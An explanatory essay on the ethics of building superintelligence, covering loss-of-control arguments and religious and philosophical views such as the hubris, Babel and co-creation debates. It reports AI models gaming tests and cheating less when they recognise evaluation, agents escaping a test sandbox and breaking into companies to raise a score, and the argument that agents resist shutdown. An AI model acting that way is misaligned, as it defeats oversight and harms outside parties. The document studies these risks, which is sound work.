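# Should humans build superintelligence? Arguments for restraint and for acceleration

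## What superintelligence is and what people disagree about

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they intend to build it. Whether they should is a moral question as well as a technical one, and both religious and secular thinkers have argued each side. Some argue on moral grounds for restraint, which means not building superintelligence, or building it later or more slowly than would be possible. Others argue for acceleration, the view that advanced AI should arrive as soon as possible, or at least sooner than it otherwise would.

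### The terms

Most people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, to come before superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can do, though writers define both terms differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses stricter definitions in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). There, a superintelligence has to outperform the collective expertise of humanity, and even "full" AGI has to match or beat top experts in roughly every field. The difference would matter in law, since a ban on systems that beat all experts put together would take effect later than a ban on systems that beat any one of them. Aguirre adds that intelligence has many dimensions. A machine can be far ahead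 of people in some and behind in others, so there may be no particular day on which AGI arrives.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. Human control means that people remain able to correct, limit or shut down an AI system and keep the final say over what it does. Either can exist without the other. A system might look after human welfare very well and still overrule anyone who tried to switch it off. A perfectly obedient system could be disastrous if the wrong people controlled it, and Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of a doomsday cult. Nielsen sees the main issue as how much power the system confers, whoever controls it.

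### How control could be lost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey published in February, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and a setting that gives them the access and opportunity. Most of the argument is about why machines that people built to be useful would tend to work against them.

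A modern AI model is mostly an enormous set of numbers, called weights, rather than a list of instructions that somebody wrote, as in an ordinary program. An automatic process adjusts the weights again and again, keeping the changes that improve a score. Developers choose the data and the score, but they do not write the model's aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can set a goal by editing the weights by hand.

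Training of this kind can go wrong in two ways. First, the score may be a poor measure of what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human judges that the answers were right, but did not make them more accurate. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson even if the score is a good measure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

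Developers test for such faults, but models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which was which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among that company's models.

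Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In November 2026 a researcher writing as peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a sister model, also suggest that recognising a test affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the company found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, against 32% to 36% for three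 earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether the choices got better or worse.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, whether or not the stated purpose was correct. The two November results may be compatible, since peralice's added line mentioned behaviour and so partly revealed the test's purpose. Either way, both good and bad scores on safety tests are weaker evidence than they look.

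The last part of the case concerns what a capable system would do if its aims had come out slightly wrong. In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The second, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because money, information and freedom from interference help with nearly everything. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee. On this account, a machine could resist control without malice or a love of power, because control would interfere with its goal.

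Researchers disagree about how much this predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent whose goals are drawn at random and who always takes the option with the best expected result. The paper finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim about power. But in many situations, nobody can tell which option offers more power without already knowing the agent's goals, and there the claim predicts nothing. It predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach, which is the case people worry about. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses similar tools and finds support for only some of the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, including protecting one's existing desires.

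Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presses the objection hardest. He takes as his target an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs in six steps:

1. It will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that act on their own.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
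4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad objects to steps 3 and 4, and to the size of the gap between steps 4 and 5. The fact that power would help an agent does not show that the agent will seek it, let alone that it will permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other things. He thinks today's language models understand such limits too. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give every living person tumours for research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

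That exchange proves less than it seems to. Aguirre distinguishes acting in line with human wishes from caring about them, and a model that can recognise a test question can also give the answer the tester hopes for. But Thorstad is right that the argument needs an extreme degree of misalignment, and that the textbook cases, such as the agent and its coin, fall far short of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence so far as weak, attributes this to immature tests, and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

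### Early December 2026

No laboratory has shown a system that meets the definition of superintelligence, but the abilities of existing systems have startled their makers. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies. The break-in was an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

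In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke through limits that people had set, in pursuit of an aim that people had given them. This is closer to what Bostrom described than anything in Thorstad's examples. OpenAI could still stop the agents, so the incident was not loss of control in the sense defined above. The agents were also not seeking power over anyone. The incident does, however, make one judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. In February, the report judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because agents often lost their way in long tasks.

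The public does not get everything the laboratories have, and Mythos was one example. In September Anthropic released a new model in two forms and kept the less restricted one, Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. In the accompanying *System Card* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

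Leading researchers disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. In a survey of AI researchers that year, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Leo Gao of OpenAI has compared what is coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more measured. It treats behaviour that undermines oversight as an early warning of loss of control. Other experts find loss of control implausible, either because they expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch problems in time.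 The percentages are careful guesses, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate.

### Four questions and five answers

People who argue about superintelligence are often answering different questions: whether anyone should build it, when, who should decide, and how, including with what safeguards, in what form, and with how much freedom to act on its own. An answer to one settles very little about the others. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, that is a reason to want it at some point, but it doesn't give any particular company the right to choose when. Someone may also think the current race is reckless without objecting to the goal. Aguirre would block the development of superintelligence now but allow humanity as a whole to decide to build it later.

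The main positions differ most clearly on the first two questions.

| Position | Build it? | When? | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent renunciation | No | Never, even if it were safe | It is not for human beings to make such a thing, or human life would be worse for having it |
| Conditional prohibition | Perhaps | Once stated conditions are met, such as proof of safety or public agreement | Nobody yet knows how to align or control it |
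| Pacing | Probably | More slowly than possible, without a full stop | Safety work and institutions need time to keep up |
| Acceleration | Yes | As soon as possible | Delay costs lives and progress, or gives the lead to a rival |
| Welcoming succession | Yes | Without waiting for guarantees of human control | AI may be a worthy heir to humanity |

Succession here means AI replacing humanity as the main bearer of civilisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose are both conditional prohibitions. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the summer of 2026, belongs in the third row. The positions in those two rows are similar, but they differ if the safety work fails. A prohibition then stays in force, perhaps for decades, whereas someone who only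 wanted a slower pace has to choose again.

The table has no column for who decides, because each position in it is compatible with several answers. An accelerationist may trust companies, a national government, or nobody in particular. A prohibition could rest on a treaty between a few great powers or on a worldwide vote.

### Whose welfare counts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people could never again overrule machines might count, even if nobody died. Many writers compare such a risk with the benefits of building superintelligence by using expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

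The sum of superintelligence's benefits and harms depends on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, we judge an act by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those who would exist only if we made a particular choice.

In an example with invented numbers, eight billion people are alive, with an average of 40 years left each. If they build superintelligence now, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone at once and a 90% chance that its medicine gives each of them 60 more years instead of 40. If they wait until it is safe, it kills nobody but comes too late to help anyone now alive. If humanity survives, 100 billion more people will be born, and each will live 80 years whether today's people build now or wait.

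The person-affecting view counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen, so it excludes future people. Building now gives each living person a 0.9 chance of avoiding extinction and living 60 years, or 54 expected years, while waiting gives 40. On this view, building now is better as long as the chance of extinction is below one in three.

The impersonal view adds 8,000 billion years of future life to both options. Waiting then yields 320 + 8,000 = 8,320 billion years, and building yields 0.9 × (480 + 8,000) = 7,632 billion. Building would yield more than waiting only if the chance of extinction were below about 1.9%.

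So two people can accept the same 10% risk and disagree completely about what to do. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom mainly considers the interests of people already alive, which is one reason its conclusions surprised readers who knew his earlier warnings. But either view can support waiting or haste. At a 40% risk, the person-affecting calculation also favours waiting. The impersonal calculation can favour haste if waiting brings its own dangers, such as nuclear war, or if the delay does nothing to make the machine safer. Some people reject such calculations altogether, because they think no total of extra years entitles anyone to gamble with other people's lives.

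Thorstad notes that one can also deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, and mentions three reasons for doing so. One is that the world is no better for containing people who would otherwise never have existed, which removes the 100 billion future people from the calculation. Another is that our descendants might suffer, in which case their years could count against survival. The last is that humanity's posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are, so the calculation would have to include their lives as well as human ones.

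## Overreach: the charges of hubris and of playing God

People who favour permanent renunciation often say that it is not humanity's place to make superintelligence, even if it were safe. They accuse its builders of hubris, a Greek word for overbearing pride, or of playing God. Both accusations are much older than AI. The American Prospect (2001) reported that in the debate after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, some people saw human control over genes as "the supreme act of hubris". About two years later, The Christian Century, a Protestant magazine, remarked that people who meet a new technology take refuge in old frameworks, such as talk of "playing God".

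That is fair when people use the phrase without thinking. But at least three arguments can lie behind it, and they need different evidence and would rule out different things.

### Three charges

The trespass charge is that the builders are entering a domain that belongs to God or to nature.

1. Some powers belong to God, or to the natural order, and human beings may not take them.
2. The power to make a mind greater than the human mind is one of them.
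3. So human beings may not build superintelligence.

The wisdom charge is that they are taking a power they do not know how to use.

1. Nobody should take up a power that could gravely harm others without the wisdom to use it well.
2. Superintelligence would be such a power.
3. Human beings lack the wisdom to use it well.
4. So they should not build it until they have that wisdom.

The idolatry charge is that people will end up worshipping their own product.

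1. It is wrong to give something people have made the trust, obedience or hope that they owe only to God.
2. People who build superintelligence, or live with it, will give it these things.
3. So building it will lead people into a serious wrong.

A proof that superintelligence would be harmless would not answer the trespass charge, because the alleged wrong is creating it at all. The proof would largely answer the wisdom charge, which therefore supports a conditional prohibition or pacing rather than permanent renunciation. It might even strengthen the idolatry charge, since a machine that never let anyone down would be easier to worship.

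### Prometheus, Babel and Faust

The Greek poet Hesiod told the oldest surviving version of the Prometheus story in about 700 BC. Zeus hides fire from human beings, and the Titan Prometheus steals it for them. Zeus has Prometheus chained up, and an eagle eats his liver every day. Zeus also punishes humanity by sending Pandora, who opens a jar full of disease and hardship. The story is a pure case of trespass because people suffer for the theft of fire, not for using it badly.

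Plato's *Protagoras* gives the myth a different point. Prometheus steals technical skill along with fire, but he cannot reach the political wisdom that Zeus keeps. People learn to make houses, clothes and shoes, yet whenever they gather in cities they wrong one another and scatter. Zeus lets them keep the fire and sends them justice and a sense of shame. He insists that everyone have a share of these, unlike medical skill, since one doctor is enough for many patients. On this version, it would not be enough for a few experts at an AI company to be wise.

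In Genesis 11, people who speak one language settle on a plain, bake bricks, and start to build a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens". They want to make a name for themselves and to avoid being scattered. God observes that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them, confuses their language and scatters them. The narrator never explains what they did wrong, and readers have argued about it ever since.

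In Christopher Marlowe's play *Doctor Faustus*, from about 1592, a scholar sells his soul to the devil for 24 years of magical power. The closing chorus makes the trespass charge when it warns against practising "more than heavenly power permits". Most of the play illustrates the wisdom charge, as Faustus dreams of ruling the world but uses his powers to snatch the pope's dinner and fetch grapes for a duchess. In the second part of Goethe's *Faust* (1832), Faust uses his powers for a grander project, reclaiming land from the sea. An old couple refuse to give up their cottage, and they die when the devil's men evict them. Angels save Faust's soul anyway because he never stopped striving, so Goethe's version gives little support to the case for restraint.

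The idolatry charge comes from elsewhere in the Bible. In Isaiah 44, a carpenter burns half a log to cook his dinner, carves the other half into a god, and begs it to save him.

### Leo XIV's encyclical

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) uses the story of Babel to frame a long encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching, and this one is addressed to all people of goodwill as well as to Catholics. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial labour. The Holy See Press Office released it on 25 May.

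Encyclicals are part of a pope's everyday teaching, and popes do not normally use them for their most solemn declarations of doctrine, as Adibuah (2026) explains in *What is a papal encyclical?*. Catholics owe this everyday teaching "a religious submission of the intellect and will", which in practice means they should presume that the pope is right. An encyclical of 1950, which The Catholic Weekly quotes in *What exactly is an encyclical?*, says that such letters do demand assent. Leo warns, however, that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, which leaves room to accept his principles but dispute a particular judgement about the technology. Non-Catholics have no duty to defer to the pope and can judge the encyclical only by its arguments.

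Leo contrasts two building projects. At Babel, people build without reference to God, out of fear and a wish to make a name for themselves, with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". The other is the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls in the Book of Nehemiah. Nehemiah, a Jew serving the Persian king, hears that the city is in ruins. He fasts and prays, asks the king's permission to rebuild, inspects the damage in silence, then gives each family its own section of wall to repair. Leo concludes that the main choice is between a power that tries to dominate and a people who share the work, rather than between "yes" and "no" to technology.

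Leo mostly makes the wisdom charge. He quotes the theologian Romano Guardini, who wrote that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well", and Pope Paul VI, who warned that technical progress without moral progress will eventually turn against humanity. He defends adopting AI more slowly "at times", and wants politics to be able to slow things down. He barely makes the trespass charge, and even allows that innovation can be a way to take part in God's creation. He does reject "Promethean dreams" of self-sufficiency, but his complaint is that people look to technology for a salvation that only God can give.

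Leo seems to go further when he writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". The sentence follows an attack on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and a defence of those limits. It is most naturally read as saying that nothing should take humanity's place. He cannot mean that AI must never surpass humans at any task, because he grants that it often outdoes human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. His sentence would rule out welcoming AI as humanity's successor, but it is much less clear whether it would also rule out a superintelligence that stayed under human control.

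*Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026), published in The Objective, criticizes Leo for spending almost the whole letter warning against Babel and very little of it on how to rebuild Jerusalem. The complaint matters for superintelligence in particular, because it is harder to see how families could divide up the training of a single enormous model than the building of a wall, which splits easily into sections.

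### What was wrong at Babel?

Many believers reply to the trespass charge that God condemned the builders of Babel for their pride, or for forcing everyone into one project, and not for building itself. Nehemiah and Noah both build with God's approval.

*The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) collects some of the many Jewish sources that support the second reading. In one rabbinic story, the tower grew so tall that a brick took a year to reach the top. The builders sat down and wept when a brick fell, but nobody stopped when a worker fell to his death. The medieval commentator Nachmanides saw the builders' fear of scattering as a refusal of God's earlier blessing to fill the earth. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks read the story as the Bible's first criticism of empire, and saw the many languages as part of what God had wanted all along.

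The reply works against anyone who cites Genesis 11 as a ban on ambitious technology, but it is a much weaker defense of today's AI companies. Polonetsky and Tene point out that two governments and about half a dozen companies hold most of the computing power, money and talent for advanced AI. If the fault at Babel was one project for everyone, a machine that a handful of people build and everyone must live under looks very similar.

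But the same reading also counts against a worldwide ban, one of the main proposals for restraint. Polonetsky and Tene distrust the idea of a single global framework for AI and prefer many jurisdictions with different rules. The investor Peter Thiel takes this worry much further and associates global control of technology with the Antichrist. Plurality is a good protection when each builder's mistakes stay local, but it does little if a single builder's loss of control over a machine could harm everyone.

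Reading Babel as a story about pride may also be too comfortable. In the Catholic magazine America in June 2026, the Hebrew Bible scholar Cathleen Chopra-McGowan argues that the builders really could do whatever they proposed, and that this worried God. She sees a pattern in God keeping immortality from human beings in Genesis 3 and taking away their shared language in Genesis 11 to stop them concentrating too much power. Her reading partly revives the charge of trespass, since it makes some human powers unacceptable to God however humble the people who hold them. But her own conclusion is political, because she thinks the story warns against gathering human power into a single system.

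She is also uneasy about Nehemiah, who later in his book boasts of beating men and pulling out their hair because they had married foreign women. His walls protected the people inside, but they also shut others out. Leo's contrast still illustrates two ways to organise work, but it needs care as a guide to who should govern AI, since Nehemiah was an imperial official who enforced his rules by violence.

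### Idols and rebels

The fullest Catholic statement of the idolatry charge predates Leo's election. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture that Pope Francis approved, discusses the hope that AGI will bring unimaginable advances. It warns that some people, having lost touch with God, look to AI for meaning, and it calls substituting a human artefact for God idolatry. Psalm 115 mocks idols that "have mouths but do not speak", and the note says AI may be more seductive than such idols because it does speak, or seems to. It adds that people would really be worshipping humanity itself, which would become "enslaved to its own work".

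The note expressed less concern about machines that escape control. It said existential risk deserved serious attention, but called misuse by malicious people the more pressing concern. Some Christian writers have kept the same order of priorities even after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment 18 months later. In September 2026 the religion blogger religionprof (2026) wrote in *Religion And Rogue AI* that the big concern was not a sentient machine rebelling but that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine". A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?*, the same blogger wrote that the real threat came from "the humans holding the keys".

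Other Protestants were divided that autumn. In *AI takeover*, an article for Evangelicals Now, Milla Ling-Davies asked several British Christian scientists and ministers about the prospect of human extinction. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought it was overblown but expected AI agents to be able to do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was cynical about companies that began urging caution just as their share prices looked shaky. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, cited Babel and the human habit of using technology to find fame and security outside God. None of them wanted to reject AI outright.

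Vinay Samuel, a theologian in India, told an evangelical webinar in October that tool-making had been part of God's design from the start, but that AI had revived an ancient urge "to play God". According to Christian Daily International, he compared reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules with the biblical account of human disobedience. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, said, "AI wants to be God." He told Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, that in about 50 years of preaching he had never encountered anxiety as great as today's.

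The Canadian Muslim Journal's editorial *Humility or Hubris* (November 2026) combines the fear of idolatry with the fear of rebellion. It responds to a Toronto lecture in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover. The editorial compares superintelligence with Iblis, the Qur'an's Satan, who fell through pride in his own superiority, not a lack of intelligence. It objects to talk of an all-knowing, all-powerful machine because the oneness of God, *tawhid*, separates the Creator from everything created. It also likens the promise that technology will end human frailty to Satan's offer to Adam of a "Tree of Immortality". The editorial still welcomes AI that helps doctors and newcomers, and it supports global limits on superintelligence.

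The clearest case of AI worship is Way of the Future, a church founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski. The University of Chicago Divinity School quotes its 2015 filing, which set out to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and announced a new version in 2023, with a "couple thousand people" by his own count, according to *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* in The MIT Press Reader. That is a tiny following. Religious language is far more common among AI's builders and critics. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, describes hopes of overcoming death alongside fears of the end of civilisation, but a person can hope that a machine will cure cancer without worshipping it.

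Isaiah's joke depends on the log being unable to save anyone, but a superintelligence might save a great many people, so its admirers would not be making the carpenter's mistake. An evangelical article from The Gospel Coalition responds by distinguishing capability from nature, arguing that AI may outperform the people whose writing it learned from but has no moral agency and does not bear God's image. For a believer, that settles the question of worship but leaves open how far to rely on the machine's advice, which most users will have to decide. The psalm is more helpful on reliance. Polonetsky and Tene, drawing on the writer Yuval Levin, cite its warning that those who trust in idols come to resemble them, so people who treat judgement as mere computation may lose the habit of judging.

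### What philosophers make of the phrase

Philosophers have mostly looked for an argument in "playing God" that does not depend on God. A political dispute over gene splicing gave them an early opportunity. In 1980 the leaders of three American religious bodies, one Protestant, one Catholic and one Jewish, wrote to President Carter about the danger from "those who would play God". A presidential commission asked theologians what this meant and published its findings as *Splicing Life* in 1982. The theologians thought that gene splicing raised questions of responsibility, but not that it took a power humans must never have.

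The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why the phrase "playing God" still grips people. His *Prospect* essay *Playing God* (1999) is about genetics and the boundary between chance and choice. He argues that people have always treated some things, such as a child's genes, as nobody's doing, and that ideas of blame and responsibility depend on which things those are. When science moves the boundary, people fear that someone will do wrong, and also that they will no longer know what wrong is. Dworkin took the fear seriously but did not think it a reason to stop. In the version in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he wrote that mortals had played with fire since Prometheus, and that the alternative was cowardice.

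Dworkin's account fits superintelligence badly. IVF and gene editing turn matters of chance into matters of human choice, and people can respond by taking responsibility for them. The courage Dworkin calls for assumes that people will still be making the decisions afterwards, but a machine beyond human control would take matters out of human choice without returning them to chance.

C. A. J. Coady's chapter "Playing God" (2009) starts from the traditional belief that God is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. To play God is to act as if one had godlike knowledge, power or goodness when one does not. John Weckert, in a later chapter on the same phrase, also looks for a secular meaning in it, and treats it more as a warning about human limits than as proof that an act is wrong. Both interpret "playing God" as something close to the wisdom charge.

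### Do the charges forbid too much?

If an argument against superintelligence would also have ruled out the lightning rod, that is a reason to doubt it. Soon after Benjamin Franklin proposed lightning rods, some people thought it presumptuous to guard against the thunder of heaven. Franklin replied in a 1753 letter that thunder was no more supernatural than rain, and that people saw nothing wrong with building roofs to keep out rain.

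People who make the trespass charge have no good answer to Franklin unless they list the powers reserved to God. Critics have put many things on that list, including IVF. Brookings (2016) recalls that in the 1970s many of them thought IVF as momentous a step as human cloning, but that test-tube babies soon seemed ordinary, partly because they were such a blessing. The paper also regrets how little anyone had stopped to think. That is a fair point, since getting used to something does not make it right, and the Catholic Church still opposes IVF. But Genesis does not mention making minds, so a believer who accepts lightning rods, IVF and gene splicing has to explain why making minds is different.

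The charge of overreach is even harder for an unbeliever to make, because appealing to nature instead of God doesn't work. John Stuart Mill showed why in his essay *Nature* (1874). If "nature" means everything that happens, nobody can break its rules. If it means whatever happens without human interference, every useful act breaks them, including digging a well. The only trespass an unbeliever can object to is one against other people. A company that decides alone to build superintelligence commits that trespass, because a decision that puts everyone's life at stake belongs to everyone.

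People can also make the wisdom charge carelessly. After an earthquake shook Boston in 1755, the minister Thomas Prince suggested that Franklin's lightning rods had helped to cause it by drawing electricity into the ground. He was wrong, and a rule against acting whenever somebody suspects an unknown danger would have let lightning burn houses needlessly. But a faulty rod threatens one building, and its owner can take it down. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, was a harder case because a dangerous microbe might spread. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that matched the risk of each kind of work. Regulators relaxed the rules as experience grew, and within a few years bacteria were making human insulin.

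The wisdom charge therefore leads to sensible conclusions in these cases, as long as its first premise is about grave harm that others cannot easily undo. An unbeliever can accept nearly all of it. It also applies more strongly to superintelligence than to gene splicing, because biologists could learn from small mistakes in a sealed laboratory, whereas developers might not get a second attempt with a system able to escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the company's agents, which is some evidence for the premise that the builders are not ready.

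Two objections remain. The first is that nobody can say how much wisdom would be enough, so "not yet" may become "never" without anyone having argued for it. This is a real weakness, so conditional prohibitions need conditions that someone can check. The second is that a superintelligence might itself supply the wisdom humanity lacks. But people would have to know its advice was good before they relied on it, and they couldn't know that without having already solved much of the alignment problem.

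The idolatry charge forbids very little by comparison, because it condemns an attitude that a builder could avoid while continuing to build. People use lightning rods and IVF without worshipping them. The secular form of the charge concerns deference. Keane and Shapiro, writing in The Spectator, argue that people tend to treat processes they cannot explain as divine, and that chatbots exploit this tendency by speaking in certainties. Users then give up their autonomy and leave ethical questions to the machine. People can lose control in this way without a rebellion, because they can still hold the off switch but stop believing that they are entitled to use it.

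With today's chatbots, the remedy is to ask for reasons and check them, but that becomes harder as the systems improve. Polonetsky and Tene imagine markets and institutions designed by a superhuman machine, as opaque to people as the bond market is to an ant. People living under such institutions could check the machine's record, but often not its reasons. Whatever their religious beliefs, they would have to take much on trust.

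## Co-creation: religious reasons to build

Many believers reject the trespass charge, and some go much further. They hold that God calls human beings to take part in creating and completing the world, an idea known as co-creation. On this view, people who could make something good and decline to do so may be neglecting a duty. Applied to superintelligence, the argument runs:

1. God calls people to heal and to create.
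2. Superintelligence would heal and create more than anything else people could build.
3. So God calls people to build superintelligence.

Jews, Christians and Muslims can all find support for the first premise in their scriptures, and some Buddhists have proposed a counterpart that doesn't involve God. But most of the thinkers who developed the idea were thinking of medicine and machinery, which people would continue to control, so the duty much less clearly covers a machine its makers could not control.

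### Dominion, care and the created co-creator

In Genesis 1:28, God tells the first human beings to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over the animals. In Genesis 2:15, he puts Adam in the garden of Eden to till it and keep it, and the Hebrew verb for tilling also means "to serve". Christians who defend technology tend to start from the first verse, and those who worry about it from the second. Neither verse gives much support for building a machine beyond human control. People who built one would be giving up the rule that the first verse grants them, and releasing something they could not call back would violate the duty to keep the garden in the second.

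The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner, who coined the term "created co-creator" in the early 1980s, built an account of human nature on these themes. In *Theology's Truth and Scientific Formulation*, he proposed that the purpose of *Homo sapiens* is to stretch the systems of nature so that they can share freely in God's purposes. The word "created" matters as much as "co-creator" because people did not make themselves and only rework what already exists, whereas God creates from nothing. In *The Human Factor* (1993), Hefner added that what people make should be judged by whether it leads to the most wholesome future for the nature that produced them, including the whole human community.

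Unlike most theologians of his generation, Hefner asked whether humans, as co-creators, might create a co-creator of their own. *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (Patheos, 2023), an interview by his fellow theologian Ted Peters, gives his answer. Hefner said that robots will become more like humans the better they serve human needs, just as humans will become more like God the better they serve God's purposes. He thought that robots could one day function as humans without being human. He also borrowed the theologian Paul Tillich's word "demonic" for something good that turns against itself, and said that a robot's workings can become evil even if nobody designed it for evil.

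Hefner's theology therefore allows for an AI co-creator, but only one that serves. His parallel between God and human makers also gives reason for concern, because in Christian teaching God's co-creators rebelled almost at once. Anyone who takes the parallel seriously should expect AI co-creators to do the same.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, gave technology a larger role. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he described evolution as a progression towards greater complexity and consciousness, from matter to life to thought. He thought human minds, joined by technology, were forming a thinking layer around the planet, which he called the "noosphere". He believed history was converging on an "Omega Point", where minds would unite with one another and with God. In a 1947 essay, he listed electronic computers among the things that would speed up collective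 thought.

Teilhard insisted that Omega already exists and draws the world towards itself, so engineers cannot build it, though a reader could easily take superintelligence for the next step towards it. He also thought that union with Omega would make each person more fully themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a machine replacing humanity. And even if evolution has produced greater and greater minds so far, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to produce the next one. The Vatican warned in 1962 that Teilhard's works contained serious errors, though later popes have cited him with approval.

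In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV briefly endorses co-creation, telling AI developers that "in one sense" innovation "can represent human participation in the divine act of creation". He concludes that this gives them a responsibility. Because every design choice reflects a vision of humanity, he argues, developers must be transparent, answer to the communities they affect, and make sure that what they are cultivating is a genuine good. He compares them to artists and writers, who have to think about the values their work conveys. The comparison fits AI agents less well because, unlike a novel, an agent can act after its developers have finished it.

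The preceding paragraph limits this permission. In it, Leo asks for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the race for dominance and kept from dominating humanity. He also denies that technical power brings a right to govern. Across the two paragraphs, he approves of innovation as long as people stay in charge, and a developer who quotes only the second paragraph leaves out that condition.

### The man Rava made

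In a short story from the Babylonian Talmud, translated in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the fourth-century rabbi Rava declares that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no reply. Zeira concludes that a colleague made the man and says, "Return to your dust!" In the next lines, two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, and a calf is created for them, which they eat.

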